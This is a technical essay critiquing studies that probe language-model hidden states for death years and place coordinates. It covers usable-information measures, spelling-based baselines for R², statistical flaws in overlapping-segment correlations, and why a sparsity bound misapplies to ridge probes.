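All these scores except the error itself describe groups of inputs. Judging whether the death year of one particular bishop is decodable requires a score for a single input. *Understanding Dataset Difficulty with V-Usable Information* (Ethayarajh, Choi and Swayamdipta, 2021) offers one based on how much information a given type of predictor can use. An encrypted film review still contains information about whether the reviewer liked the film, but an ordinary classifier can't use it. Conversely, a language model's layers can make information in the input easier to use.

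The method trains two predictors of the same type. One, $g'$, receives the inputs, and the other, $g$, receives a blank input $\varnothing$ and can learn only how common each label is. For an example outside the training set with input $x$ and true label $y$, the pointwise usable information is

$$\mathrm{PVI}(x \to y) = \log_2 g'[x](y) - \log_2 g[\varnothing](y)$$

If a model is right half the time, the blank predictor for a correctness probe gives the true label a probability of 0.5. The probe scores 0.85 bits on an example if it gives the true label a probability of 0.9, and −2.32 bits if it gives 0.1, which is worse than the blank predictor. Negative scores can help identify mislabeled examples. Some of the lowest-scoring sentences that Ethayarajh and colleagues found in a grammar dataset had the wrong label. The stability of scores for single examples varies between datasets. The correlation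 of these scores between models was above 0.80 on a dataset about logical inference but between 0.40 and 0.65 on the grammar dataset.

The average over a whole dataset is its usable information. The average over part of a dataset measures how hard that part is for a predictor trained on everything. Ethayarajh and colleagues note that measuring the part's own usable information instead requires a predictor trained only on that part. Wang and colleagues did this by training a separate probe for each segment of inputs with similar uncertainty. The two approaches can give different results. A probe trained on all historical figures may do badly on medieval bishops because they are rare in its training data, while a probe trained only on medieval bishops may have too few examples to learn from.

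This framework covers R² as well, as *Measuring Pointwise V-Usable Information In-Context-ly* (2023) mentions. Garg shows that if a probe predicts a bell curve of fixed width around its best guess, the average usable information is proportional to R² times the variance of the labels. For a single person with death year $y$, the same reasoning gives a score proportional to

$$(y - \bar{y})^2 - (y - \hat{y})^2$$

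where $\bar{y}$ is the average death year and $\hat{y}$ is the probe's prediction. Suppose the average is 1600 and the probe misses two people by 19 years each. Someone who died in 1799 scores 39,240, and someone who died in 1610 scores −261. The second person's death was already easy to guess, so a 19-year error is worse than no probe at all. Scoring single inputs does not remove the effect of label spread, and the plain error in years is easier to interpret for comparing individual names.

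### Floors and ceilings

A blank predictor is a very weak baseline, because a name gives away a good deal before any language model processes it. Garg proposes reading R² between two reference points. The floor is the best R² available from some simple information $O$, which the researcher should specify before looking at the probe's score. The ceiling is the best R² available from the full input $I$. For a target $T$,

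$$\text{floor} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid O)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}, \qquad \text{ceiling} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{Var}(T \mid I)]}{\mathrm{Var}(T)}$$

Each fraction is the share of the target's variance that remains unexplained even by the best possible predictor. The normalized score is the share of the range between the floor and the ceiling that the probe recovers:

$$U = \frac{R^2 - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}$$

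An R² of 0.6 gives a normalized score of 0.25 with a floor of 0.5 and a ceiling of 0.9, but 0.83 with a floor of 0.1 and a ceiling of 0.7. A poor probe can score below the floor.

Garg tested the idea on a problem where both reference points can be calculated exactly. A meta-analysis combines many studies of the same effect, giving more weight to the precise ones. Garg trained small transformers on simulated sets of 32 studies. For each study $i$, a model received the reported effect and its sampling variance $\sigma_i^2$, and it had to predict the overall effect. The ideal weights also depend on $\tau^2$, the amount by which the true effect varies from study to study, which the model never saw. The probe's target was the logarithm of the total precision:

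$$T = \log \sum_{i=1}^{32} \frac{1}{\sigma_i^2 + \tau^2}$$

The floor uses only the sampling variances. The ceiling also uses the reported effects, because their scatter gives some indication of $\tau^2$. Garg then changed the simulation so that sampling noise became the larger source of variation. The results for the largest transformer were:

| | Original data | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Raw R² | 0.64 | 0.40 |
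| Floor | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Ceiling | 0.82 | 0.47 |
| Normalized score | 0.78 | 0.82 |

From the raw scores, one would conclude that the model represented the target much less well on the shifted data. But noisier studies reveal less about $\tau^2$, and no predictor could have done better than 0.47. The probe recovered about the same share of what was available. (The small rise from 0.78 to 0.82 is within the variation between training runs.)

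Subtracting the floor alone would not have revealed this. When all the predictors were linear, the gain from adding the hidden states to the simple information fell from 0.58 to 0.31, and the available range fell almost in proportion, from 0.62 to 0.33. The range shrank mostly because the ceiling fell. A range can also shrink because the floor rises, which happens if the target comes to depend less on what the model has to infer.

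The experiment is convincing evidence that R² can fall without the representation getting worse, but it doesn't show that the model predicted well after the shift. The model's average squared prediction error rose twelvefold, going from nearly the same as an ideal estimator's to about twice as large. The comparison is a little unfair because the ideal estimator knew $\tau^2$, but a normalized score can clearly stay steady while the answers get much worse.

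### How much the spelling of a name gives away

Garg also calculated floors for Gurnee and Tegmark's probes, using no language model, only counts of the two- to four-character sequences in each name. "Iowa's Dallas County", for instance, contains "Iowa", a strong clue to its location. Garg trained several kinds of predictor on these counts, using the original training and test sets, and took the one that did best on validation data.

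| Dataset | Spelling floor | Published R² (smallest / largest Llama-2) | Normalized score |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.88 / 0.91 | 0.70 / 0.77 |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.80 / 0.86 | 0.63 / 0.75 |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.22 / 0.36 | −0.17 / 0.04 |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.79 / 0.83 | 0.46 / 0.58 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.16 | 0.79 / 0.89 | 0.75 / 0.86 |
| News headlines | 0.45 | 0.56 / 0.75 | 0.21 / 0.54 |

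Spelling predicts a surprising amount about places around the world, but the probes do much better, so the claim that Llama-2's hidden states contain geographic information holds. The evidence for the claim about New York is weaker. The floor's 95% confidence interval there runs from 0.29 to 0.37, which includes the largest model's score and lies above the smallest model's. Gurnee and Tegmark had suggested that sufficiently large models could eventually form detailed maps of cities, but the improvement with size could equally come from making better use of borough names and street numbers. Their own test also suggests this, since leaving out a whole borough raised the largest model's proximity error to 0.433, not far from the 0.5 of random guessing.

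The table also shows that comparing raw scores across datasets can be misleading. The smallest model has an R² of 0.79 for both historical figures and creative works, but its normalized scores are 0.46 and 0.75. This may be partly because the test set for creative works contains only creators who are absent from the training set, so spelling clues from one artist's titles can't help with another's.

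These normalized scores are approximate. Nobody can calculate the true ceiling for a list of place names, because predicting a city's location takes knowledge that the training examples do not contain. Garg set the ceiling to 1, which makes positive normalized scores too low if the true ceiling is lower. The floor is also an estimate, and if a better spelling-based predictor would raise it, the scores are too high. The comparison is slightly uneven because the floor could come from a nonlinear predictor, while the published probes were linear. A probe that scores below the floor has therefore not shown that the hidden states contain geographic information beyond what the spelling provides, though they still might. Llama-2 dates from 2023, so a current model might well score above the New York floor.

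The normalized score becomes unstable when the floor is close to the ceiling. Garg reanalyzed probes that infer a user's age from a conversation and found that age could be predicted from the wording alone with 98% accuracy. One probe was 96% accurate, but its normalized score was −0.78. Comparing the raw scores is more sensible in such cases.

The choice of simple information used to set the floor matters even more. Barenholtz used static word vectors, lists of numbers computed once for each word from the words that tend to appear near it. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name gave an R² of 0.42 to 0.57 for death years, similar to Garg's spelling floor. Barenholtz then used a vector for each person's Wikipedia article, computed from the words around links to the article and from the articles it is linked with. These vectors gave an R² of 0.80, very close to the smallest Llama-2 model's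 0.82 on the same people. If 0.80 were the floor, the model's normalized score would be less than 0.1.

The article vectors already identify the right person, and they come from the encyclopedia that supplied much of the data. They are a good baseline for testing whether a transformer's processing adds anything to learned associations. For testing whether a model encodes roughly when someone died, they are too strict and spelling is a fairer baseline, because a model that has learned to associate a person with the Napoleonic Wars already has some information about the date.

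Floors can also differ between groups within one dataset. If obscure people's names are more or less revealing than famous people's, the two groups' raw scores will differ even if the language model adds the same amount for both. Comparing segments sorted by uncertainty therefore requires a separate floor for each segment, calculated with the same split and number of training names as the probe.

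## Testing whether uncertain inputs are harder to probe

Wang and colleagues appear to have run the only direct test of the hypothesis so far. They sorted inputs by response uncertainty, trained a separate probe on each stretch of the sorted list, and found that probes generally did worse where the answers varied more. The direction of the result is believable, but the size of the correlations is less so, because most of the stretches share most of their items.

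### How the experiment worked

The test used Gurnee and Tegmark's six datasets, three with years as targets and three with the coordinates of places. The six models had 8 to 72 billion parameters: Llama 3.1 8B and 70B, Qwen 2.5 14B and 72B, Mistral-Small 24B and Gemma 2 27B. All were instruction-tuned (trained further to follow requests), whereas Gurnee and Tegmark had used base models, which only continue text.

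For each model, Wang and colleagues sorted the items by the variance of their sampled answers, from highest to lowest, and divided the list into overlapping segments. With Llama 3.1 8B, for example, each segment had 6,000 items and started 1,000 items after the previous one, so the first contained items 1 to 6,000 and the second contained items 1,001 to 7,000.

They then trained a new ridge probe on each segment, using the hidden state at the last token of the name, from a layer about three quarters of the way through the model. They used four fifths of the segment to train the probe and choose the penalty λ, and the remaining fifth to test it. They repeated this with five random splits and averaged the scores. They then calculated the correlation between the segments' average uncertainty and their probe scores.

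Every segment for a given model has the same number of items, so a shortage of training data in the uncertain segments can't explain the result. But the probes were short of data in every segment. A segment of 6,000 items leaves at most 4,800 training examples for a probe with 4,096 weights, so the fit depends heavily on the penalty. For this reason, models with larger hidden states got larger segments, with 8,000 items for the three mid-sized models and 12,000 for the two largest.

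Wang and colleagues used two rank correlations, which depend only on the order of the segments. Spearman's is the ordinary correlation between two sets of ranks. Kendall's is the share of segment pairs that the two measures order the same way, minus the share that they order differently. If the hypothesis is correct, both should be close to −1.

### The correlations

These are the Spearman correlations between variance and R² for three of the models:

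| Dataset | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 72B | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures | −0.98 | −0.92 | −0.99 |
| Songs, films and books | −0.99 | −0.94 | −0.97 |
| News headlines | −0.71 | −0.68 | −0.99 |
| New York City places | −0.96 | −0.99 | −0.88 |
| US places | −0.98 | not reported | −0.96 |
| World places (20,000 most uncertain) | −0.92 | −0.97 | −0.99 |

Across all six models, Wang and colleagues reported 34 such correlations. All are negative, 26 are −0.90 or stronger, and the weakest is −0.67, for news headlines on Qwen 2.5 14B. Kendall's correlation was −0.89 for historical figures on Llama 3.1 8B, which means about 94% of the pairs of segments were in the predicted order. For headlines on Qwen 2.5 72B, it was −0.41, or about 70% of the pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance.

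Scoring the probes by rank correlation instead of R² gave similar results, with Spearman values from −0.66 to −1.00. This is somewhat reassuring because the spread of the true years or coordinates affects a probe's rank correlation less than its R².

Wang and colleagues report no US results for Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B because both models gave such consistent coordinates for almost all US places that the places could not be usefully sorted by variance. For a similar reason, they kept only the 20,000 places in the world dataset with the most varied answers and left out the other 19,585. These choices make sense for calculating a correlation, since the order of items that all have a variance near zero is mostly noise. But the hypothesis predicts the best probe scores on the omitted places, and it would have been easy to check whether those scores were high.

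Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with entropy for the three datasets of years. Their table of these results seems to contain a labeling mistake. In the half that uses R², every Kendall value is stronger than the Spearman value beside it, which is the reverse of the usual pattern. For historical figures on Llama 3.1 8B, the table gives −0.96 for Kendall and −0.87 for Spearman. An inequality from 1950, which *On the exact region determined by Kendall's tau and Spearman's rho* (2015) attributes to Daniels, limits how far the two can differ. With $\tau$ for Kendall's correlation and $\rho$ for Spearman's,

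$$|3\tau - 2\rho| \le 1$$

The published pair gives 1.14, which is impossible, but swapping the labels gives 0.69. Most of the other pairs in that half of the table also break the rule, so the two columns are almost certainly swapped. The other half looks right except for one cell.

The mistake doesn't affect the conclusion. With the labels corrected, the Spearman correlations between entropy and R² run from −0.82 to −0.99. The weakest results, those for headlines, are stronger with entropy than with variance. The correlation goes from −0.68 to −0.91 on Qwen 2.5 72B and from −0.71 to −0.99 on Llama 3.1 8B. The probes are trained the same way in both cases, so the weak results for headlines probably have more to do with sorting by variance than with the hidden states.

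The choice of measure matters even more for Pearson's correlation, which tests for a straight-line relationship. Pearson's correlation with R² ranged from −0.89 to −0.99 for entropy, but only from −0.07 to −0.73 for variance. A few extreme answers can make one segment's average variance very large, and Pearson's correlation is sensitive to such outliers. For example, if R² rises by the same amount at every step across 32 segments, but nearly all the variance is in the first segment, Spearman's correlation is −1 while Pearson's is only about −0.30. The low Pearson values for variance are therefore compatible with a consistent trend, but they do rule out predicting probe performance from variance with a simple linear formula.

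### Changing the settings

Wang and colleagues tested other temperatures, prompts and segment sizes, mostly on Llama 3.1 8B and historical figures. The correlation was fairly stable on this model at temperatures from 0.1 to 1. They also varied the temperature on Mistral-Small, and list very high and very low temperatures among the extreme settings in which the conclusions may fail. One would expect this, since nearly all the answers agree at a very low temperature, leaving little variation to sort by, and even well-known dates begin to vary at a very high one.

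Changing the prompt made a clear difference:

| Prompt | Spearman, variance and R² |
|---|---|
| "Return the death year of" and the name (default) | −0.98 |
| Instruction to play a historian, then "when did … die?" | −0.96 |
| Instruction to return the death year, then "when did … die?" | −0.85 |
| "What is the death year of …? only return the year." | −0.78 |

The correlation is strong with all four prompts, but the −0.98 in the main results is the strongest. The names and hidden states were the same each time, so wording alone can move the coefficient by 0.2. Wang and colleagues used simple prompts throughout and say the relationship may also not hold for complex ones. They did not ask the models to reason step by step before answering. Doing so could change both the answers and how much they vary.

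Changing the size of the segments or the distance between them (the stride) had little effect within a moderate range, except when segments were very small or strides were large. Wang and colleagues explain that small segments make the probes unstable, while large strides leave too few segments for a reliable correlation. Both explanations are reasonable, but a large stride also removes the overlap between segments, so the test is least dependable when its data points are most independent.

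Wang and colleagues saw the stronger correspondence only in instruction-tuned models. In base models, the probe could fit well even though the replies were disorganized and often failed to answer the question. Varied answers can therefore result from a model being bad at answering questions in general, rather than from anything about the person in the prompt.

### How many segments are really separate

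The list is sorted from most to least uncertain, so average uncertainty always falls from one segment to the next. The correlation therefore depends only on whether the probe scores rise along the list, and the overlap between segments makes a chance rise more likely.

Suppose uncertainty were unrelated to decodability, but one stretch of 1,000 names was hard to probe, perhaps because many of its dates were wrong in the source. With segments of 6,000 names and a stride of 1,000, this stretch would appear in up to six consecutive segments and lower the score of each. Those low scores could be mistaken for six independent observations, even though they have the same cause. Neighboring segments also share five sixths of their names, so their scores rise or fall gradually, which is easily mistaken for a trend.

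The next table gives the approximate number of segments in each analysis and, in brackets, the largest number that could fit without overlapping. The counts are calculated from the published dataset sizes, segment sizes and stride.

| Dataset | Segments of 6,000 (Llama 8B) | Segments of 8,000 (mid-sized models) | Segments of 12,000 (two largest models) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Historical figures | 32 (6) | 30 (4) | 26 (3) |
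| Songs, films and books | 26 (5) | 24 (3) | 20 (2) |
| US places | 24 (4) | 22 (3) | not reported |
| News headlines | 23 (4) | 21 (3) | 17 (2) |
| World places (20,000) | 15 (3) | 13 (2) | 9 (1) |
| New York City places | 14 (3) | 12 (2) | 8 (1) |

If 32 independent scores had no relationship to uncertainty, Spearman's correlation would have a standard deviation of 0.18 around zero, and a value of −0.98 would be practically impossible. With six scores, the standard deviation is 0.45, and a correlation of −0.77 or lower arises by chance about once in 20 tries. The effective number of independent scores for the historical figures is above six, because segments that partly overlap still add some information, but it is much closer to six than to 32.

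New York City is the extreme case. Each segment contains 12,000 of the 19,838 places, so any two segments share at least 4,162, however many segments there are. The correlation of −0.99 for Qwen 2.5 72B therefore comes from fewer than two segments' worth of separate data. With eight segments, all of them contain the same 5,000 places in the middle of the list. Wang and colleagues may have used a different number, since they report Kendall correlations of −0.80 and −0.96 for the two largest models, and eight segments without ties can't produce either value.

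Averaging over five random splits doesn't help with this, because all five use the same items. It only reduces the noise from how a particular segment is divided.

All 34 correlations are negative, which is better evidence than the size of any one of them. The 34 tests are not independent, because they reuse the same six datasets of names, and models trained on similar text are probably unsure about many of the same names. If we count each dataset once and treat its sign as a coin toss, the chance of six negatives is 1 in 64. Luck alone is therefore unlikely to explain the direction of the result, but this gives little reason to trust the coefficients to two decimal places.

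Besides luck, differences in R² between segments could come from how widely their true years or coordinates are spread, because the spread affects R² even if the typical error is the same. Barenholtz removed from the hidden states everything that linearly predicted a person's century, and the R² for death years dropped to 0.01 or less. So a segment's R² on historical figures largely measures how well the probe sorts people into centuries, and it depends on which centuries the segment contains.

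This could bias the results in either direction. A model is more likely to be wrong by a century about when a pharaoh died than about when a president did, so sorting by variance probably puts many ancient people in the uncertain segments. Their death years are widely spread, which raises R² and works against the hypothesis, so the true relationship could be stronger than the published one. In another dataset, the uncertain segments could just as well have the narrower spread.

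The random splits may also contribute to the correlation. Wang and colleagues split each segment at random. Garg notes that Gurnee and Tegmark's original split keeps all of a creator's works on the same side, and does the same for New York places that belong to one complex. The input for a creative work names its creator, as in "Stephen King's It", so under a random split a probe can learn roughly when King was publishing from some of his titles and apply that to the rest. If the works with consistent answers come mostly from famous and prolific creators, this shortcut helps the probe more on the confident segments. Part of the correlation would then arise even if the hidden states contained equally good information about each individual title.

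### From groups to single names

Averaging over thousands of people removes nearly all the individual variation, so even a weak trend looks almost perfect. A correlation of −0.98 across segments therefore doesn't mean that a model's answers about one person predict how well a probe will do on that person.

The effect is easy to calculate. Let $r$ be the correlation between uncertainty and probe error across single inputs, and let each segment's score be an average over $m$ test inputs. If the segments don't overlap and there are enough of them, the correlation between segment averages is roughly

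$$r_{\text{segments}} \approx \frac{r}{\sqrt{r^2 + (1-r^2)/m}}$$

A segment of 6,000 has a test set of 1,200. If $r$ is only 0.1, uncertainty explains 1% of the variation in error between people, yet the correlation between segments is about 0.96. The formula doesn't apply exactly to the published results because R² isn't a simple average of errors, but computing any score over a large group inflates the correlation in the same way. A strong correlation between segments can therefore occur whether the relationship between individual inputs is strong, moderate or very weak.

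Rank correlations also don't show how much the probe scores change. If R² rose steadily from 0.79 in the most uncertain segment to 0.80 in the most certain one, the Spearman correlation between uncertainty and R² would be −1, even though the difference is negligible. Wang and colleagues plot the segment scores for Llama 3.1 8B, but their tables contain only correlations. Readers need the R² values to judge how much better probes perform when the model's answers are consistent.

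Response uncertainty could still help judge whether a whole set of inputs is worth labeling and probing, which is the use Wang and colleagues had in mind. They give three examples on Llama 3.1 8B. When asked which hour follows a given hour, the model always gave the same answer, and the hidden states for the 24 hours formed a circle in a two-dimensional plot. When asked to classify brands as luxury, fashion, sports or casual, it had an entropy of only 0.12, and brands such as Nike and Adidas appeared near each other in the plot, away from Burberry. In the third example, a linear probe predicted historical figures' years of birth well.

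These examples illustrate the idea but are a weak test of it, because Wang and colleagues chose them for their consistent answers. The method's practical value depends just as much on how it handles inputs with inconsistent answers. If a researcher skips inputs because the answers vary, but a probe would have worked on them, the method has caused a missed discovery. Estimating how often this happens would require probing many tasks with inconsistent answers as well.

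### Related results

No other team appears to have repeated the segment experiment. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) uses similar methods, with ten sampled answers per question and hundreds of probes. But its probes predict whether the model's answers will be inconsistent, so they don't test whether a fact about the world is harder to decode when the answers are inconsistent.

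Ashok and May (2025) report a related result in *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*. They had Llama 3.1 8B write an explanation before answering, and trained linear probes to predict its eventual answer from the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. When a probe was confident enough, their system returned the probe's prediction and skipped the explanation. Across 27 datasets of classification tasks, such as multiple-choice questions and sentiment analysis, this reduced the compute needed to run the model by 65% on average and never lowered accuracy by more than 1.4%.

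Accuracy rose on several datasets, which is odd for a system that only tries to predict the model's answer. Looking for an explanation in the errors, Ashok and May found that on most datasets the probe was more likely to predict the model's answer correctly when that answer was right. Its failed predictions therefore often replaced wrong answers, sometimes with right ones.

This fits the idea that some inputs are hard for both a model and its probes, but it is not a replication. Ashok and May compared the probe's errors with the model's wrong answers, not its inconsistent ones. Their probe also predicted the model's own future answer, which is almost always harder when the model is uncertain. If a model chooses B in 60% of samples and C in 40%, nothing computed from the prompt alone can predict a single sampled answer more than 60% of the time. A probe for a death year has no such limit,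 because a hidden state could indicate 1799 very clearly even if the sampled answers ranged over a decade.

Buckmann, Nguyen and Hill (2025), in *Revealing economic facts*, compared open models' written answers about economic statistics with estimates from linear probes on the same models' hidden states. One of their datasets covers 3,142 US counties, and they kept each state's counties together when splitting the data. For common statistics such as population, the written answers were at least as good as the probe's estimates. For obscure ones, such as the share of mortgages at least 90 days overdue, the probe did substantially better. The probe's advantage grew as the written answers got worse.

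That is compatible with Wang and colleagues' finding, because a probe's lead over the written answers can grow while its own score falls. For example, if the written answers' correlation with the truth were 0.9 for a well-known statistic and 0.3 for an obscure one, and the probe's were 0.9 and 0.6, the probe would do worse on the obscure statistic, but its lead would grow from 0 to 0.3. Buckmann and colleagues also compared whole variables, not single counties, and measured how accurate the answers were, not how much they varied. Their result is a good reason not to treat poor answers as proof that a probe will fail, but it doesn't establish whether probes do better or worse on inputs with inconsistent answers.

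### A better test

Most of these problems can be fixed with fairly little compute, because a new analysis could reuse the millions of sampled replies, which take the most compute to produce. Historical figures are a good place to start, since there are more than 37,000 of them and they span many centuries.

The segments should not overlap. If each has to contain 6,000 people, the dataset yields only six. But the probes don't need all 4,096 numbers in the hidden state, since Barenholtz's compression to 300 hardly lowered the R² for death years. With 300 numbers, a segment of 1,500 people would provide four training examples per weight, compared with 1.2 in the original design, and the dataset would yield 25 segments. The compression has to use only the training names, or information from the test set will leak into the probe.

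The segments should also contain the same mix of centuries. One way to do this is to sort the people in each century by uncertainty and cut each list into 25 equal parts. The first segment then combines the most uncertain part of every century, the second combines the next part, and so on. This makes the spread of death years nearly equal across segments and discards few names, although the early centuries with few people would need merging. This method compares people with their contemporaries, so it can't show whether ancient people are harder to decode than modern ones. Matching segments on entity frequency would also help, because obscurity could plausibly cause both varied answers and poor probe scores.

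Each segment also needs its own spelling floor. The test should then correlate uncertainty with the probe's R² minus that floor, and report the raw R² and the median error in years alongside it. The split should keep together songs, films and books by the same creator, and places in New York that belong to the same complex.

A permutation test can replace the usual significance tables. The researcher shuffles the uncertainty scores among people from the same century, rebuilds the segments, retrains the probes and floors, and calculates the correlation again. After $B$ shuffles, the p-value is

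$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{b : \rho_b \le \rho_{\text{observed}}\}}{B + 1}$$

where $\rho_b$ is the correlation after shuffle $b$. The numerator counts the shuffles that produce a correlation at least as negative as the real one. With 999 shuffles and 25 segments, this takes about 25,000 small regressions for the probes and as many again for the floors, but no new replies from the language model.

The same test would also work on the original overlapping segments. The shuffled data would have the same overlap, so drift caused only by shared items would appear as often in the shuffled results as in the real ones. This is probably the simplest check to run on the published results, and it would show how surprising a correlation of −0.98 or −0.68 is.

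Individual names need a different analysis. Cross-validation can give each person a prediction from a probe that was not trained on that person. The errors in these predictions can then be correlated, within each century, with the variance or entropy of the answers. This would measure the relationship at the level where people are most likely to apply it, and the correlation could be far weaker than the one across segments.

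Finally, the test should include the inputs with consistent answers. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B answered so consistently about US places that no meaningful correlation was possible, but if the hypothesis is right, probes should still do well on nearly the whole dataset. If they did badly on a large group of places with almost identical answers, that would be stronger evidence against the hypothesis than a weak correlation on headlines.

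## Why uncertain inputs might be harder to probe

If probes do perform worse on names that draw varied answers, there are at least three possible reasons. Information about the year might be spread across more of the numbers in the hidden state, which could make it harder for a probe to learn. The hidden state might contain less information about the year. Or the name might be rare in the training data, which might cause both inconsistent answers and poor probe scores. Wang and colleagues favor the first explanation, but their case for it has serious gaps. Missing information is a simpler explanation, and rarity is a likely reason for the information to be missing.

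### Tracing an answer back to the hidden state

Wang and colleagues hypothesized that a probe and the model's own answer rely on the same numbers in the hidden state, and that more of these numbers matter when the answers vary. To estimate how much each number matters, they used AttnLRP, a version of layer-wise relevance propagation for transformers. AttnLRP starts with the model's score for an output, such as one token's logit, and divides it among the numbers in the previous layer that produced it. It then divides each number's share, called its relevance, among the numbers one layer further back, and so on.

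In a linear layer, the shares are proportional to the contributions. If unit $j$ adds up contributions $x_i W_{ji}$ to get the total $z_j$, and has relevance $R_j$, then input $i$ receives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i W_{ji}}{z_j} R_j$$

For example, suppose three inputs contribute 6, 3 and −1 to a unit, for a total of 8. If the unit's relevance is 4, the inputs receive 3, 1.5 and −0.5, which add up to 4.

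Attention is harder to handle because it multiplies attention weights by values, and both depend on the input. *AttnLRP* (Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues, 2024) gives each factor half the relevance. It approximates the softmax by a linear function near its current input and lets a leftover term absorb some relevance, because a softmax gives nonzero outputs even when all its inputs are zero. The calculation takes about as much computation as one backward pass through the network, far less than deleting thousands of numbers one at a time. The method also works for units inside the network. In one demonstration, disabling a relevant neuron and activating another changed the model's output from "Arctic" to "Desert".

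Relevance only estimates what deleting a number would do, and splitting it equally between multiplied terms in attention can make the estimate poor. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with the product 2 × 3 × 4. If a network multiplies 2 and 3 first, the inputs receive relevances of 6, 6 and 12. If it multiplies 3 and 4 first, they receive 12, 6 and 6. But in either order, replacing any one input with zero changes the output by 24.

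You et al. also compared AttnLRP with a simpler variant that sends no relevance through the attention weights. On BERT, an older language model, the simpler variant better matched the effect of deleting each input, and the improvement came mostly from the middle and late layers. Wang et al. read the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B at layer 25 of 32, so the relevance had to pass back only through late layers. The problem may be smaller in Llama than in BERT, but treating the relevance rankings as exact would be unwise.

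### What the masking experiments found

Wang and colleagues ranked the numbers in the hidden states by relevance to the model's answer, set the least relevant ones to zero, and measured how well a probe still worked. When they trained the probe on complete hidden states and tested it on masked ones, the top 30% of the numbers gave about the same R² for historical figures as the full set. When they retrained the probe on masked hidden states, the top 20% was enough. Retraining the probe gave a similar result for Llama 2 13B, an older model.

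They call this strong evidence that the model and the probe rely on similar features. It would be stronger with a comparison between the top 20% of the numbers and a random 20%, which they do not report. The top 20% is 819 numbers, and Barenholtz's probe for death years lost little accuracy when its input was compressed to 300. That compression could combine all 4,096 numbers, which a random selection can't do, but a retrained probe might still do quite well with 819 random ones.

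Retraining may also let the probe learn from the mask itself. If each name has its own mask, the pattern of zeros depends on the answer from which the researchers traced the relevance. If the model answers 1799 for one person and 1450 for another, the two masks may leave different values unmasked, and the probe could learn to tell the patterns apart.

To relate this to uncertainty, Wang and colleagues picked three subsets of 5,000 items with low, medium and high response uncertainty. They trained one probe on the whole dataset and tested it on each subset while masking more and more of the hidden state. The next table shows roughly how much of the hidden state they had to keep in each subset for the probe to do about as well as it did without masking.

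| Dataset and probe score | Low uncertainty | High uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| Historical figures, R² | top 20% | top 40% |
| Historical figures, rank correlation | top 5% | top 10% |
| Songs, films and books, rank correlation | top 5% | top 30% |

The pattern is consistent and also appeared when the subsets were chosen by entropy instead of variance. But the same probe made the predictions for every subset, so the experiment measures how sensitive those predictions are to masking. It doesn't show that a probe has more trouble learning from uncertain names, which must be true for the explanation to hold.

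The thresholds also depend on the score. Replacing a number with zero shifts all the probe's predictions if the number's average isn't zero, which lowers R² but not rank correlation. This may partly explain why the low-uncertainty figures needed 20% of the numbers by one score and only 5% by the other.

Even if relevance is more spread out for uncertain names, missing information could be the cause. A few strong contributions may account for most of the logit for 1799 when the hidden state contains clear evidence for that year, but when the evidence is faint, many small contributions might add up to a slightly higher logit for one year than for another. The same lack of information would also make the probe do badly.

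### The sparsity argument

Wang and colleagues also give a mathematical reason why more important features should lead to worse probes. They cite a bound that holds with probability at least $1-\delta$:

$$L(\hat{w}) - \hat{L}(\hat{w}) \le C\sigma^2\sqrt{\frac{s \log d}{n}}$$

$L(\hat{w})$ is the probe's error on new data and $\hat{L}(\hat{w})$ is its error on the $n$ training examples. The hidden state has $d$ numbers, of which $s$ have nonzero weights in the true linear relationship. $C$ is a constant, and $\sigma^2$ measures the noise. The paper argues that varied answers involve more features, so $s$ is larger and the probe generalizes worse.

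This argument doesn't work for the probes because the bound comes from the theory of the Lasso, a kind of regression that penalizes the sum of the weights' absolute values and sets many weights to exactly zero. The probes use ridge regression, which penalizes the sum of the squared weights and generally leaves them all nonzero.

The difference matters because the Lasso's penalty is central to the proof. van de Geer and Bühlmann (2009), in *On the conditions used to prove oracle results for the Lasso*, derive a version for data without noise:

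$$\lVert f^* - f^0 \rVert^2 \le \frac{\lambda^2 s}{\phi^2}$$

Here $f^*$ is the function the Lasso fits, $f^0$ is the true function, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. The constant $\phi$ is positive only if the inputs satisfy a "compatibility condition", which restricts how they can be correlated with one another. The proof compares the sums of the absolute values of the fitted and true weights, so it does not apply to a penalty on the squared weights.

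In fact, the error of ridge regression can't depend on $s$ in this way. Suppose the death year depends on just one number in the hidden state, so $s$ is 1. Now rotate the space of hidden states with a matrix $Q$, so that every new number is a mixture of the old ones. The year can then depend on all 4,096 numbers, which makes $s$ equal to 4,096. But if the weights rotate as well, neither the predictions nor the penalty changes:

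$$(Qw)\cdot(Qh) = w \cdot h, \qquad \lVert Qw \rVert = \lVert w \rVert$$

A ridge probe therefore gives identical predictions before and after the rotation, although $s$ has increased by a factor of 4,096.

Liang and Tan (2024), in *On Ridge Estimation in High-dimensional Rotationally Sparse Linear Regression*, use this property to work out what ridge error does depend on. Ridge does well if the target lies along a few directions in which the inputs vary a lot. With $k$ such directions, the error can shrink in proportion to $k/n$, but only if the inputs vary much more along these directions than along the rest. *Noise misleads rotation invariant algorithms on sparse targets* (2024) proves that, when only a few inputs matter and the data are noisy, methods unaffected by rotation do worse than some simple methods that aren't. A ridge probe is therefore poorly suited to taking advantage of a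 small number of important features.

The bound would be weak support even for a Lasso probe. Going from 819 to 1,638 features raises it by 41%, but a higher upper limit on the error doesn't mean the error itself is higher. The bound also covers only the gap between the errors on new and training data, which can be small for a probe that does badly on both.

Also, a bound of this kind is useful only when $s$ is a small fraction of $d$. Ordinary regression doesn't assume sparsity, and its error grows with $d/n$. Ignoring constants, assuming sparsity gives a better guarantee only when $s \log d < d$. For a hidden state with 4,096 features, that means fewer than about 490 important features, or 12% of the total. With 819 important features, $s \log d$ is about 6,800, which is more than the total number of features.

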